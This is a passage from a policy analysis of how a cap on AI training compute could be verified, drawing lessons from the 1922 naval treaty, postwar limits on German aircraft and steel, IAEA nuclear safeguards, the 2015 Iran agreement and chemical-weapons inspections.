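How easily a limit on compute can be verified depends on what it limits, because a large cluster is easy to detect but its current workload is not. Verifying a cap on the number of chips requires only counting them, but such a cap restricts commercial use as well as training. Coe and Vaynman note in a footnote that the great powers of the 1920s and 1930s could have banned all motor vehicles, civilian and military, and checked compliance without inspections. They would have lost the economic benefits of vehicles, and Coe and Vaynman's model does not cover agreements that impose such a loss. An agreement to switch off the world's AI chips would be similar.

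A cap on training runs still allows commercial use of the same chips, so inspectors have to check what the chips are running. Unless they can do this without learning much else, the cap falls in the dead zone, where inspections thorough enough to detect violations would reveal too many secrets. Governments could reduce this exposure by moving their intelligence and military work to separate buildings that inspectors never enter, but one of those buildings might be large enough for a forbidden run.

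### Separating proof of compliance from other secrets

In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), Vaynman argues that to ease the trade-off, an inspection tool would need to collect only what the parties have agreed on and let the inspected state confirm this for itself. She calls this combination "demonstrable control". It is hard to achieve, partly because the inspecting side may have to explain how its equipment works, which can be a secret too.

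Daley applies the idea to compute, using a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China. Each country would declare in advance any training run above a compute threshold, and undeclared runs above the threshold would be illegal. Laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters would keep tamper-evident records. A joint technical body would compare these records with chip inventories and ask for access if they did not match. Both countries could still train models of any size. Daley expects them to accept even this agreement only if neither believes that a small lead in AI would give it lasting dominance.

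To check that a run stayed below the threshold, the technical body might ask for data on chip numbers, connections, network traffic and the training itself. It could also learn from this data how fast a country can mobilise its chips, which sites do national security work, and how a leading laboratory organises its most valuable process. Daley therefore requires "filterability", which means that the proof of compliance must be separable from everything else in the data, and that the inspected country must be able to verify what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He cites work that reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but considers it conjecture that anyone could do the same for frontier compute against a hostile state.

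Software that can detect a forbidden training run can also extract secrets from harmless-looking records, so better analysis does not necessarily help. A series of compliance reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. Combined with satellite images, power use and job advertisements, the reports might reveal when the next model is due. An inspecting state can also store the data and analyse it years later with stronger AI. Daley expects governments to respond by handing over less. Domestic opponents could then cite the gaps to call the agreement unverifiable. Negotiators would ask for more access to satisfy them, which would revive the original fear of espionage.

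Daley's feedback loop is plausible, but he argues for it without measuring how quickly either effect grows. The effect of better analysis on agreements may depend on where the data come from. If better analysis finds more in satellite images that a state already has, it improves detection without new disclosure, and Vaynman (2021) expects such improvements to make agreements more likely. Daley's loop applies when a state must hand over records it could have kept private. Outside observation can find a large computing site but probably cannot measure a training run, so a cap on frontier compute would depend heavily on records from inside the site.

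A cap would also be harder to sustain than Daley's declaration scheme, because a violator gains a model that nobody else may lawfully build. This makes G larger in Coe and Vaynman's model, so monitoring has to be better, which usually means more disclosure. Early detection also matters more under a cap. Daley notes that if inspectors discover a run only after somebody has finished and copied the model, they are too late to prevent anything.

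### How far to trust the theory

The dead zone contains only five episodes. The data set records that states considered limits on three of them (cyber weapons, drones and space) and failed to agree, but for motor vehicles it records only that no agreement exists. Cyber weapons and modern drones are also recent, so it may be too early to judge them, as it would have been for rockets in the 1960s.

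The ratings depend on judgement because the code book lists questions about each property but gives no formula for combining the answers. Vaynman and Volpe decided which property mattered most and gave an overall rating of high or low. The code book also tells them to note whether people at the time worried about telling the uses apart. Such worries often appear in the records of failed negotiations, so the outcome may have influenced the rating that is supposed to explain it.

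Vaynman and Volpe give chemical technology and biotechnology the same ratings for the period after 1953: military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, integration is low in the armed forces, and integration is high in the economy. Yet they put biotechnology in the dead zone and chemical technology with nuclear power, in the group where agreement is more likely. If they moved chemical technology to the dead zone, the dead zone would have two agreements in six episodes, one of them with intrusive inspections. This one classification matters for compute because industry uses compute, like these two technologies, more widely than armies do.

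Aeroplanes raise a similar doubt. Vaynman and Volpe rate military and civilian aeroplanes as easy to tell apart for the whole period since 1903, but Coe and Vaynman attribute the failure to limit air forces between the wars largely to the difficulty of distinguishing the two.

The two studies also explain the missile agreements of the 1970s differently. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe argue that the rockets had changed, and that American satellites had already located the main Soviet launch sites by 1962. Both changes probably helped, but it is hard to tell from a single case which was decisive. For compute, Coe and Vaynman's explanation implies investing in better surveillance, while Vaynman and Volpe's implies investing in data centres whose use is easier for outsiders to identify.

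Politics may matter more than the technology. Vaynman and Volpe hold other causes equal, so their theory describes the obstacles a technology creates but does not predict whether states will agree to limit it. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that rivals must first be willing in principle to make a deal, and doubts that today's rivals are. New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* summarises a 2026 book in which Vaynman argues that changes of leadership or social unrest can make adversaries more willing to limit arms. But these changes do not make a technology easier to inspect.

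Finally, people can redesign technology and inspections. The negotiators of the 1987 missile treaty accepted a factory sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing details of the permitted missiles made there. *AI Verification*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests checking only whether a military system contains AI chips and which parts they control, which would keep the rest of the system private. Engineers could build inference data centres with links too slow for large training runs, or chips that report only the size of a run.

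Military and civilian rockets became easier to tell apart because armies wanted missiles in protected silos and space agencies wanted larger boosters, so nobody had to pay extra to make them different. Cloud companies, by contrast, earn more from chips that can switch between training and inference as demand changes, so governments would have to pay or force them to give up that flexibility.

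## Historical cases: limits on ships, aircraft and steel, 1919 to 1952

Between 1919 and 1952, governments limited large ships, aircraft and steel, all of which civilian industry also made or used. Five naval powers negotiated the limits on warships among themselves, while the victors of the two world wars imposed the limits on German aircraft and steel. All three sets of limits used numerical ceilings, as a compute cap would.

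### Warships: the Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were planning or building fleets of battleships that their taxpayers did not want to fund. In February 1922 they signed a treaty with France and Italy that limited the total tonnage of each navy's capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers, and of its aircraft carriers. The treaty text, in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), gives these ceilings:

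| Country | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the total capital ship tonnage of the United States, Britain and Japan in a ratio of 5:5:3, with about 1.7 each for France and Italy. A capital ship could not exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. Most carriers could not exceed 27,000 tons, though each country could build two of up to 33,000. Other warships could not exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns larger than 8 inches, but the treaty did not limit their number. With a few exceptions, no country could start a new capital ship for ten years. To make the figures comparable, the negotiators defined a ton as 2,240 pounds and measured every new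 ship ready for sea but without fuel. A compute treaty would need a similar definition of a FLOP.

The treaty left civilian shipping almost entirely unrestricted. Article XIV forbade owners to prepare merchant ships in peacetime for conversion into warships, except that they could strengthen the decks to carry guns of up to 6 inches. The exception mattered most to Britain, which had by far the largest fleet of fast liners. At the time of the 1927 Geneva conference, Britain had forty or more liners and other large merchant ships that could take such guns, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *From 1 June to 1 July* (1927). American naval officers worried that a treaty giving them equality in warships had left them inferior at sea. The original American proposal had already noted that merchant ships become more important as navies shrink.

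Delegates to the Conference on the Limitation of Armament limited the ships that carried aircraft but not the aircraft themselves, because aircraft had civilian uses. In the American opening proposal, President Harding and his secretary of state, Hughes, suggested no ceiling on naval aircraft because navies could readily adapt some commercial types (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1921). British officials made a similar point about chemicals, according to a newspaper report (*Limiting War Weapons*, Papers Past). They argued that nations could not stop making industrial chemicals in peacetime just because an enemy might turn them into poison gas, and that submarines were easier to ban because they had no commercial use.

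The treaty had no inspection clause. Each government had to tell the others when it authorised, laid down and completed a replacement capital ship or carrier, and to report the ship's tonnage and main dimensions. Other governments could check much of this because a battleship took years to build in a known shipyard, but they could not weigh the ship to check its tonnage.

The ceilings on capital ships held for as long as the treaty lasted. Hoffman, a Marine Corps officer who taught history at the US Naval Academy, counts 66 ships that the signatories scrapped, most of them outdated or unfinished. He also notes that Japan completed no new battleships during the building holiday, which a later treaty extended to fifteen years. The United States had also proposed ceilings on cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but the delegates agreed on none of them, according to an official report in the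 National Library of New Zealand. Navies then competed in cruisers instead. By 1927 Japan had 214,000 tons of modern cruisers in service or under construction, against 155,000 for the United States. The 10,000-ton limit became the standard size for a new cruiser, and *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary* (Costlow, 2022) quotes a naval historian who concluded that the conference had made cruisers substantially larger and better armed.

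The treaty's definitions also left gaps. It defined a carrier as a ship of more than 10,000 tons. The head of the US Navy told Congress in 1928 that this let the Navy build any number of smaller ones, according to Papers Past's *United States Navy*. In 1930 the five powers signed a second treaty in London, which closed this gap and limited the cruisers, destroyers and submarines of the three largest navies. It allowed Japan 60% of the American tonnage in heavy cruisers, 70% in light cruisers and destroyers, and equal tonnage in submarines.

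Japan also broke or evaded some of the rules. It understated the size of new cruisers, which exceeded the limit for their class by as much as 3,000 tons, or 30%. From 1934 it built naval support ships that its yards could finish as oil tankers, submarine tenders or carriers. Two of them became the light carriers Zuihō and Shōhō, after conversions of about a year each. Until converted, they did not count towards the carrier ceiling. Hoffman puts the American carriers Lexington and Saratoga 3,000 tons over their limit as well. He finds no sign that the larger Japanese cruisers changed the outcome of any battle, so the violations probably mattered less than the lawful shift to building cruisers.

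The pause in building battleships, which everyone regarded as the decisive weapon, had the unplanned effect of encouraging work on their successor, the aircraft carrier. The treaty let navies convert some unfinished battlecruisers into carriers and left them plenty of unused carrier tonnage. *The Washington Naval Treaty* (Somogyi and Blanton, 2022), a history from the US Navy's own historians, credits these terms with a significant part in the rise of the carrier, which became more important than the battleship in the Second World War. A cap on large training runs could similarly push developers towards methods that need less training compute, which the cap would not cover.

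Under the treaty's terms, one country's withdrawal ended it for all. Japan gave the required two years' notice in December 1934, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. Japan had started designing much larger battleships in 1934, which was legal, and laid down the first in 1937. Outsiders knew little about them. In May 1937, the U.S. Naval Institute's *United States* (1937) reprinted a March newspaper story about rumours that Japan planned one or two ships of 45,000 tons with 18-inch guns. The finished Yamato had 18-inch guns, but it displaced about 72,000 tons when loaded with fuel. The United States, Britain and France had signed a new treaty limiting guns to 14 inches. When Japan rejected that limit, the US Navy decided to put 16-inch guns on its next two battleships.

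Historians disagree about whether the treaties left the United States unprepared for war. Costlow argues that they did, partly because Congress would not pay for ships that the next conference might abolish. The U.S. Senate's *The Decline and Renaissance of the Navy, 1922-1944*, a wartime document, similarly describes a country "lulled into sleep". Hoffman replies that Congress wanted to save money anyway. Between 1923 and 1932 it authorised fewer ships than the treaties permitted, and in 1936 the navy was still more than 50,000 tons below its carrier ceiling. Arms Control Wonk's *Naval Treaties* (2012) quotes Henry Stimson, who led the American delegation in 1930, blaming Congress and the president for the lack of ships. Congress may have been reluctant partly because it expected further treaties, but Hoffman's evidence suggests that the ceilings themselves rarely limited American building.

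These writers all agree that the treaty suited existing budgets. Britain had assumed since 1919 that it would fight no major war for ten years, and Japan's navy minister already knew his country could not afford the fleet it had planned. Costlow adds that Japanese officials accepted a lower ratio than they wanted because they expected to lose a building race with American shipyards. A country far behind in AI chips might accept a ceiling for the same reason. But the 1922 limits saved governments money, whereas a compute cap would prevent companies from making investments they expect to be profitable.

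### Aircraft: the rules for Germany after Versailles

The Treaty of Versailles banned German military and naval air forces in 1919. It also banned the manufacture and import of all aircraft and engines for six months, so that Germany could not rebuild an air force while the victors were removing the old one. The ban on manufacture and import lasted until May 1922 because the Allies wanted Germany to hand over its military equipment first, according to the U.S. State Department's *Section III.—Air clauses (Art. 198 to 202)*.

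Germany could then build civil aircraft, and the Allies had to decide what counted as one. They wrote nine rules, which Germany accepted in May 1922. An aeroplane was military if it could fly faster than 170 kilometres an hour at a height of 2,000 metres or carry a useful load of more than 600 kilograms. The British foreign secretary later gave these two figures to Parliament, in Hansard's *German aviation restrictions*. Papers Past's *German Air Traffic*, a newspaper report of July 1922, adds that an aeroplane also counted as military if it could climb to 4,000 metres, fly without a pilot, carry more than a set amount of fuel, or take military fittings. The Allies also limited the size of airships, capping rigid ones at 30,000 cubic metres.

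The speed limit was lower than the top speed of a good 1918 fighter, about 200 kilometres an hour. The Allies were trying to make civil aircraft too slow and too weak to be worth converting to military use. The limits protected the Allies without requiring anyone to judge an owner's intentions, but airlines also wanted faster aircraft with larger loads. According to a report in Papers Past, the director of the German aircraft makers' association protested that no sharp line yet separated military from civil aircraft, and that the rules would hold back work on safer flying. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the Allies needed a whole list of tests to distinguish the two, which supports his first point. It also casts some doubt on Vaynman and Volpe's judgement that military and civilian aeroplanes were easy to tell apart throughout this period.

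An Allied control commission had supervised the surrender of Germany's aircraft. In 1922 a smaller body, the Aeronautic Committee of Guarantee, took over to enforce the nine rules. German factories had to declare themselves, and the authorities had to register every aircraft, pilot and student pilot and give the committee the list. Makers could keep only as many engines and spare parts as civil aircraft needed. Within Germany, the committee could therefore check both the design of each aircraft and the size of the industry.

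It could check neither outside Germany. In the July 1922 report, the French air minister describes German construction in Holland, Switzerland and Spain as a delicate matter. Several of the best-known firms went abroad in these years. Anthony Fokker took his business to the Netherlands, Dornier built flying boats in Italy, and Junkers set up factories in Sweden and near Moscow. The German army secretly trained military pilots at Lipetsk in the Soviet Union from 1925. The Allies could ban imports of military aircraft into Germany, but that did not stop German engineers from gaining experience abroad.

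Ordinary commercial progress also made the performance limits that defined a civil aircraft too strict. In March 1924 the German government asked for changes because aviation had advanced since 1922. Allied experts heard the German experts and unanimously recommended some relaxation. In June 1925 the Allies raised the speed limit to 180 kilometres an hour and the load limit to 900 kilograms. The load limit had risen by half in three years, without the Allies accusing Germany of cheating.

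The performance rules ended the next year as part of a wider political settlement. Germany had accepted its western borders in the Locarno treaties of 1925 and was about to join the League of Nations. Under an agreement made in Paris in May 1926, the Allies withdrew the committee and its restrictions, and Germany confirmed that it would have no military air force. The Allies now relied on limiting the number of military and police pilots. No more than 36 members of the army and navy could hold pilot's licences over a six-year period, and no more than 50 police officers could hold them. Germany also had to keep lists of aircraft factories, engines, pilots and flying organisations available to the League. The U.S. State Department's *Aerial navigation (Art. 313 to 320)* records that German commercial aviation grew rapidly afterwards.

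That growth helped Germany rearm. Erhard Milch, a director of the national airline Lufthansa, became the senior official in the new air ministry in 1933 and organised the expansion of the air force. The airline's standard transport, the Junkers Ju 52, served as a temporary bomber, and Heinkel presented its He 111 bomber to the public as a fast airliner. In March 1935 the government announced that it had an air force.

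Civil aviation gave Germany pilots, managers, designs and a few factories, but not an air force ready for war. The German aircraft industry had only about 4,000 workers when Hitler took power in January 1933, and more than ten times as many two years later. Most of the expansion therefore came after the government had decided to rearm, when no inspectors were left in the country and the former Allies were unwilling to stop it by force. A strong civil industry shortened the time Germany needed to rearm, but it is hard to say by how much, because the Soviet training site and secret military budgets also helped.

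### Steel: the ceilings on German industry

In 1945 the Allies wanted to prevent Germany from fighting another war, and steel was the basis of its arms industry. In March 1946 the four occupying powers (the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union) adopted a plan that let Germany keep enough plant to make 7.5 million tons of steel a year but capped production at 5.8 million. Germany had made over 20 million tons a year just before the war. The Allies planned to dismantle the surplus plant and take much of it as reparations. They also banned some products, including aircraft and ocean-going ships.

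The ceiling applied to all steel, because a mill that made plate for bridges could also make it for tanks. Allied planners tried to estimate how much steel a peaceful Germany would need if its people lived no better than the European average. Their estimate left little for rebuilding the housing and railways that the war had wrecked. Quotas on chips based on legitimate demand, such as those that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose, would require a similar forecast.

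Checking steel production was comparatively easy because steelworks are enormous and use large amounts of coal, and because the Allies occupied the country. At first each military government supervised its own zone. In January 1949 the three Western powers set up the Military Security Board, whose staff inspected German industry and advised on which restricted activities to license. A separate International Authority for the Ruhr, created the same year, decided how much of the region's coal, coke and steel Germany had to export.

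The Western powers nevertheless kept raising the ceiling:

| Plan | Area | Ceiling (million tons a year) | West German output that year (million tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1946 | All four zones | 5.8 | About 2.6 |
| August 1947 | American and British zones | 10.7 | About 3.1 |
| April 1949 | The three western zones | 11.1 | About 9.2 |

The ceiling was well above actual production in all three years. Shortages of coal, transport and food limited output more than the ceiling did, though dismantling removed plant that the industry would later have used. The main argument for raising the ceiling was economic, since Britain and the United States were paying to feed the people in their zones because Germany could not export enough to buy its own food. Former president Herbert Hoover, who toured the country for President Truman in early 1947, reported that Europe could not recover while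 the Allies restricted German industry. France objected to the higher ceiling because it wanted German coal for its own steelworks and security against Germany.

The Cold War also weakened the limit on German steel, because once the Western powers saw the Soviet Union as the main threat, a productive West Germany became useful to them. War broke out in Korea in June 1950, and steel was soon scarce. The Allies had limited German steel to prevent rearmament, but that September the American, British and French foreign ministers agreed that Germany could exceed the ceiling where the extra steel would help Western defence. West German mills made about 12.1 million tons that year, a million more than the 1949 plan allowed.

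Shared control of coal and steel replaced the ceiling on German steel production. In May 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed putting French and German coal and steel under a common authority, which he hoped would make war between the two countries materially impossible. Six countries signed the treaty creating the European Coal and Steel Community in April 1951. When the treaty took effect in July 1952, the remaining limit on German steel ended, and the Community's institutions took over from the Ruhr Authority.

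The Community's executive, the High Authority, could demand information from steel companies, check it and fine those that refused or lied. It could also set production quotas in a severe slump. These powers applied to French, Italian, Belgian, Dutch and Luxembourg companies as well as German ones. Germany's neighbours no longer limited German steel output, but they gained a common market in steel and regular information about the industry's investment and production. The arrangement depended on good relations and American military protection, so it is weak evidence of what mistrustful rivals would accept.

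### What carries over to a compute cap

The Allies loosened the limits that restricted civilian business, while the limit that restricted only warships stayed fixed until the treaty ended. They relaxed the aircraft rules after three years and abandoned them after four. They raised the steel ceiling twice in just over three years and let Germany exceed it the following year. Limiting a navy to 525,000 tons of battleships took no business away from shipping companies, so no industry lobbied against the limit during its fourteen years. Three cases chosen for their relevance cannot establish a rule, but companies have a reason to oppose limits that reduce their business, and that applies to AI too.

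A cap on the FLOP used in a training run falls between these cases. It leaves existing AI services unrestricted, as the naval treaty left freighters. But it prevents companies from offering better models, much as the rules of 1922 prevented German airlines from flying faster aircraft. A limit on the number of chips would be closer to the steel ceiling, because it would restrict every customer.

*Distinguishability* was highest for warships. A battleship has armour, turrets and a hull that no freighter needs, so rivals could identify one long before it was finished. Liners with strengthened decks and support ships designed to become carriers were harder to classify, but they made up a small part of world shipping. Most AI data centres are hard to classify in this way. Japan's support ships also needed about a year in a shipyard to become carriers, whereas a cluster can switch from commercial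 work to frontier training with only a change of software.

Battleships also took longer to build than models take to train. Japan gave notice in December 1934, was free of the limits from January 1937, and commissioned its first new battleship in December 1941. That gave the other powers seven years to respond, though they used the early ones badly. Under Miotti's draft treaty, rivals would have about eleven months, made up of six months' notice and a 143-day training run on 1% of the world's chips. In 1922 the powers could tolerate notification without inspection partly because a late discovery still left them time to build ships in reply.

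The limits on Germany relied on a degree of coercion that would be impossible in a compute agreement between the United States and China. Allied officers could enter German factories because Germany had lost a war, and after 1945 the Allies governed the country. Even so, the limits lasted only as long as the victors thought them worth keeping. By 1950 the Western powers had good information about German steel and ample authority over it, but they let production rise because they feared the Soviet Union more than Germany. Better inspection would not have kept the limit in place. A government that came to see AI as essential to its defence could make the same choice about a compute cap, even one it had designed.

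## Historical cases: inspection inside nuclear, chemical and missile plants

After the First World War, Allied inspectors also had to check ordinary German factories, and they often could not tell lawful machinery from unlawful. According to Vaynman and Volpe's appendix, the inspectors had orders to separate general-purpose machines from those meant for making weapons, but many machines could do both. Rheinmetall made artillery under the guise of railway work. AI chips are general-purpose in the same sense. Under later agreements, inspectors mostly looked for particular materials or products instead, and nuclear, chemical and missile plants could keep operating during inspections.

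### Nuclear plants

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets countries without nuclear weapons run reactors and fuel plants, provided they open all their nuclear material to checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Natural uranium contains 0.7% uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share to 3–5% for most power stations and about 90% for bombs. Reactors also create plutonium, which a chemical plant can separate from the used fuel.

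The IAEA measures its task in "significant quantities", each roughly the amount of nuclear material from which somebody might be able to make a bomb. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* explains that this is not the same as a critical mass, because it allows for losses in processing. The agency also sets a detection time, the longest it should take to notice that material has gone. According to passages of its glossary quoted in the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the agency assumes that the country has secret workshops ready and has already built and tested every other part of the bomb. It must therefore detect the loss in about the time the country would need to turn the material into a weapon component.

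| Material | Significant quantity | Time to convert | Goal for detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | Days to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| Uranium enriched to 20% or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 | Days to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium in used fuel | 8 kg | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

Inspectors check a plant's books much as an auditor checks a warehouse:

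missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The material balance is never exactly zero, because instruments have errors and material sticks to pipes. In a large plant, the error alone can exceed a bomb's worth. Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. A standard error of 1% in the yearly balance, the IAEA's benchmark for such plants, would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. A theft would have to be about 3.3 times that error, or 264 kg, for inspectors to have a 95% chance of detecting it with a 5% false-alarm rate. More frequent stocktaking makes a sudden theft easier to spot but helps less against a slow one.

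By 1994, about 70 kg of plutonium had built up inside the equipment of a fuel plant at Tokai in Japan, and the operator needed roughly two years to recover most of it. Nobody had stolen any, but the plant's records were not enough to prove that. Inspectors therefore supplement accounting with seals, cameras and short-notice visits.

Inspectors can check a plant without learning how its machinery works. Brazil put screens around the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant to protect their design, and after a dispute in 2004 the IAEA accepted an arrangement that left the centrifuges largely hidden. Inspectors mainly needed to measure the uranium going in and coming out.

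An inspector could try similar bookkeeping on a data centre. The number of chips, their speed and the hours in a year determine the most computing the site could do, and the owner would account for that total job by job. Colossus 1, running at 40% of its peak, could perform about 3.8 × 10^27 FLOP in a year. A 1% gap in its accounts would be 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 4% of a training run at a cap of 10^27 FLOP but enough for 38 runs at a cap of 10^24. Accounting could therefore support a high cap at a single site of this size, but not a low one. Across all the chips sold by mid-2026, a 1% gap would be enough for about four runs of 10^27 FLOP.

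Nuclear accounting depends on inspectors being able to weigh unused uranium. A chip's idle hours leave nothing to measure, so someone has to record what the chip does at the time, and a later visit cannot fill gaps in that record. Nuclear material also holds evidence of how it was processed. In 1992, samples from North Korea showed that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. A finished AI model does not reliably show how much compute was used to make it.

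In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that nobody can verify compliance with rules about data-centre computations today. They think governments probably could after five years of serious effort, including special monitoring hardware in the data centres.

Nuclear inspection is also limited in the countries that matter most for AI. The five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including the United States and China, accept inspection only at selected facilities under voluntary offers, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. A compute cap would require both countries to accept a degree of inspection across their own industries that they have so far asked of others.

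### The 2015 limits on Iran

In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to restrict its enrichment programme in return for relief from sanctions. For ten years, it agreed to enrich uranium with only 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type. For fifteen years, it agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and to keep no more than 300 kg (about 203 kg of uranium) of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges use. Inspectors also monitored uranium mills and the workshops that made centrifuge parts, so a secret enrichment plant would have needed secret supplies of uranium and centrifuge parts.

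The American negotiators wanted to lengthen Iran's breakout time, the time needed to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, from two or three months to at least a year. A rough calculation shows how the limits produced that figure. Engineers measure enrichment effort in "separative work units". Making 25 kg of uranium-235 at 90% enrichment from natural uranium takes about 5,400 units, if 0.3% uranium-235 is left in the waste. Iran's permitted stockpile represented about 900 units of work already done. Its permitted centrifuges could do about 0.9 units each in a year, or 4,550 in total, so the remaining 4,500 would have taken about a year. With the 19,000 centrifuges Iran had installed before the agreement, and its much larger stockpile, the same material would have taken a few months.

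Capping training runs without limiting the number of chips resembles keeping the 2015 Iran nuclear deal's 3.67% limit on uranium enrichment but dropping its limit on centrifuges. Iran could give up two-thirds of its centrifuges at little commercial cost because Russia supplied the fuel for its only nuclear power station, Bushehr. AI companies, by contrast, have paying customers for nearly every chip they can install.

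Critics objected that the limits on Iran's enrichment would expire. President Obama conceded in 2015 that breakout time could shrink almost to zero after about thirteen years, as Iran brought in better centrifuges. Faster centrifuges threatened the limit on their number, just as faster chips would threaten a limit on the number of chips.

The agreement broke down for political reasons long before then. President Trump withdrew the United States in 2018 and restored sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits. Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019, started enriching to 60% in 2021 and reduced the inspectors' access. By 13 June 2025 Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, in theory enough for about ten bombs, according to CNA's *UN watchdog calls on Iran to urgently allow 'long overdue' uranium stockpile*. Before that month's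 war, the IAEA had said it had no indication of a systematic weapons programme. Israel and the United States then bombed the enrichment sites, and a second war began in February 2026.

Inspectors now see very little in Iran. Before June 2025 they visited its facilities almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. In November 2026 the IAEA could not verify the location or condition of the 440.9 kg of more highly enriched uranium, or of another 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium. Its inspectors had visited Bushehr in September but no other facility, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. On 12 June 2025, the day before a planned inspection, Iran had told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The plant's exact location is still unconfirmed, according to Weiss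 (2026) in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access to nuclear sites*. Satellites have recorded vehicles near the tunnels where diplomats suspect the plant lies, but the pictures cannot show whether it holds any uranium. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany again pressed Iran to admit inspectors to the bombed sites, according to Murphy (2026) in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*.

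Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes, and says it need not accept full monitoring while under threat of attack. It may also want to hide what it has left. But the fear that inspections help an enemy choose targets is the obstacle Coe and Vaynman describe, and bombing has made that fear more credible. Governments could have the same fear about data centres, which are large, fragile and hard to move.

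### Chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons but allows a large civilian chemical industry to keep operating. Any poisonous chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds a type and amount that fit that purpose. Because inspectors cannot observe intentions, the convention also lists particular chemicals in three schedules, according to how dangerous they are and how widely industry uses them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the inspections.

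| Category | Example | Amount that a plant must declare, per year | Inspections in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, a nerve agent | 100 grams, for medical and research laboratories | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and mustard gas | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 49 |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used in plastics | 30 tonnes | 10 |
| Other organic chemicals | Many industrial products | 200 tonnes, or 30 if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 130 |

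Most of these amounts are reporting thresholds, so a company may lawfully make thousands of tonnes of phosgene if it declares them. Schedule 1 also sets a cap. Each country may hold at most one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, and only for purposes such as medicine, research and protection. Industry can easily accept that cap because almost nobody sells these substances.

The inspection figures come from OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). The 200 visits in 2025 covered 39 countries. OPCW plans 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027, but its director-general warned that costs, insecurity and travel restrictions might prevent it from completing the 2026 plan. Inspection rates vary widely by type of site. A country's main laboratory for Schedule 1 chemicals gets two visits a year on average, according to the American Chemical Society (ACS). The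 last category in the table contains more than 4,000 plants open to inspection, so 130 visits a year reach about 3% of them.

At most commercial plants, inspectors give five days' notice and then have a day to compare the declaration with the records and equipment and to look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals. They can take samples, which the analysis software compares with a library of relevant chemicals. The software can run in a mode that hides everything else, so inspectors learn whether a banned substance is present without learning the company's recipe. Managers can also cover equipment and lock away papers, as long as they find another way to answer the inspectors' questions. American chemical manufacturers helped work out these procedures in trial inspections and then lobbied the Senate to approve the treaty, partly because countries outside it would lose trade in some of the listed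 chemicals.

Chemists can check a plant in this way because weapon agents are identifiable molecules and often leave residues. Inspectors can also use the type of product to decide which plants deserve most attention. A month of forbidden training leaves no comparable trace on a chip. Inspectors also cannot rank data centres by what they contain, because every large, well-connected cluster of AI chips could do a forbidden run. An instrument that reported only one fact about a site's workload would protect commercial secrets as the chemical software does, but engineers would need to find something for it to measure.

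Syria shows that inspectors learn little from routine visits when a government lies about what it has. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. By March 2026 the OPCW had resolved only 7 of 26 questions about gaps in Syria's declarations, and more than 100 sites may have been part of the weapons programme. Even with a new and cooperative government in Damascus, inspectors went to a military base in January 2026 to examine 75 undeclared cylinders and found them gone. Officials said somebody had taken them to a scrapyard the month before.

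To deal with hidden sites, the convention lets any member demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, and the accused country has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can block the request by a three-quarters vote, according to NTI's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*. The accused country can wait up to 108 hours after the inspectors reach its border before letting them past the site's perimeter. Chemical traces may well survive that delay, but a data centre could switch back to serving customers before the inspectors get in.

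No country is known to have requested a challenge inspection. The United States publicly accused Iran of violating the convention in the treaty's early years without requesting one. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the American-led coalition should have requested one after the chemical attack at Douma in April 2018, instead of launching air strikes a week later. A request is risky for the accuser, which may have to reveal its intelligence and will strengthen the accused if inspectors find nothing. The threat of inspection may still have deterred some violations, but after almost thirty years nobody knows how well the procedure works. A compute treaty that relied on challenge inspections to find hidden data centres would therefore depend on a procedure with no record of use.

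### Biological plants: the protocol that failed

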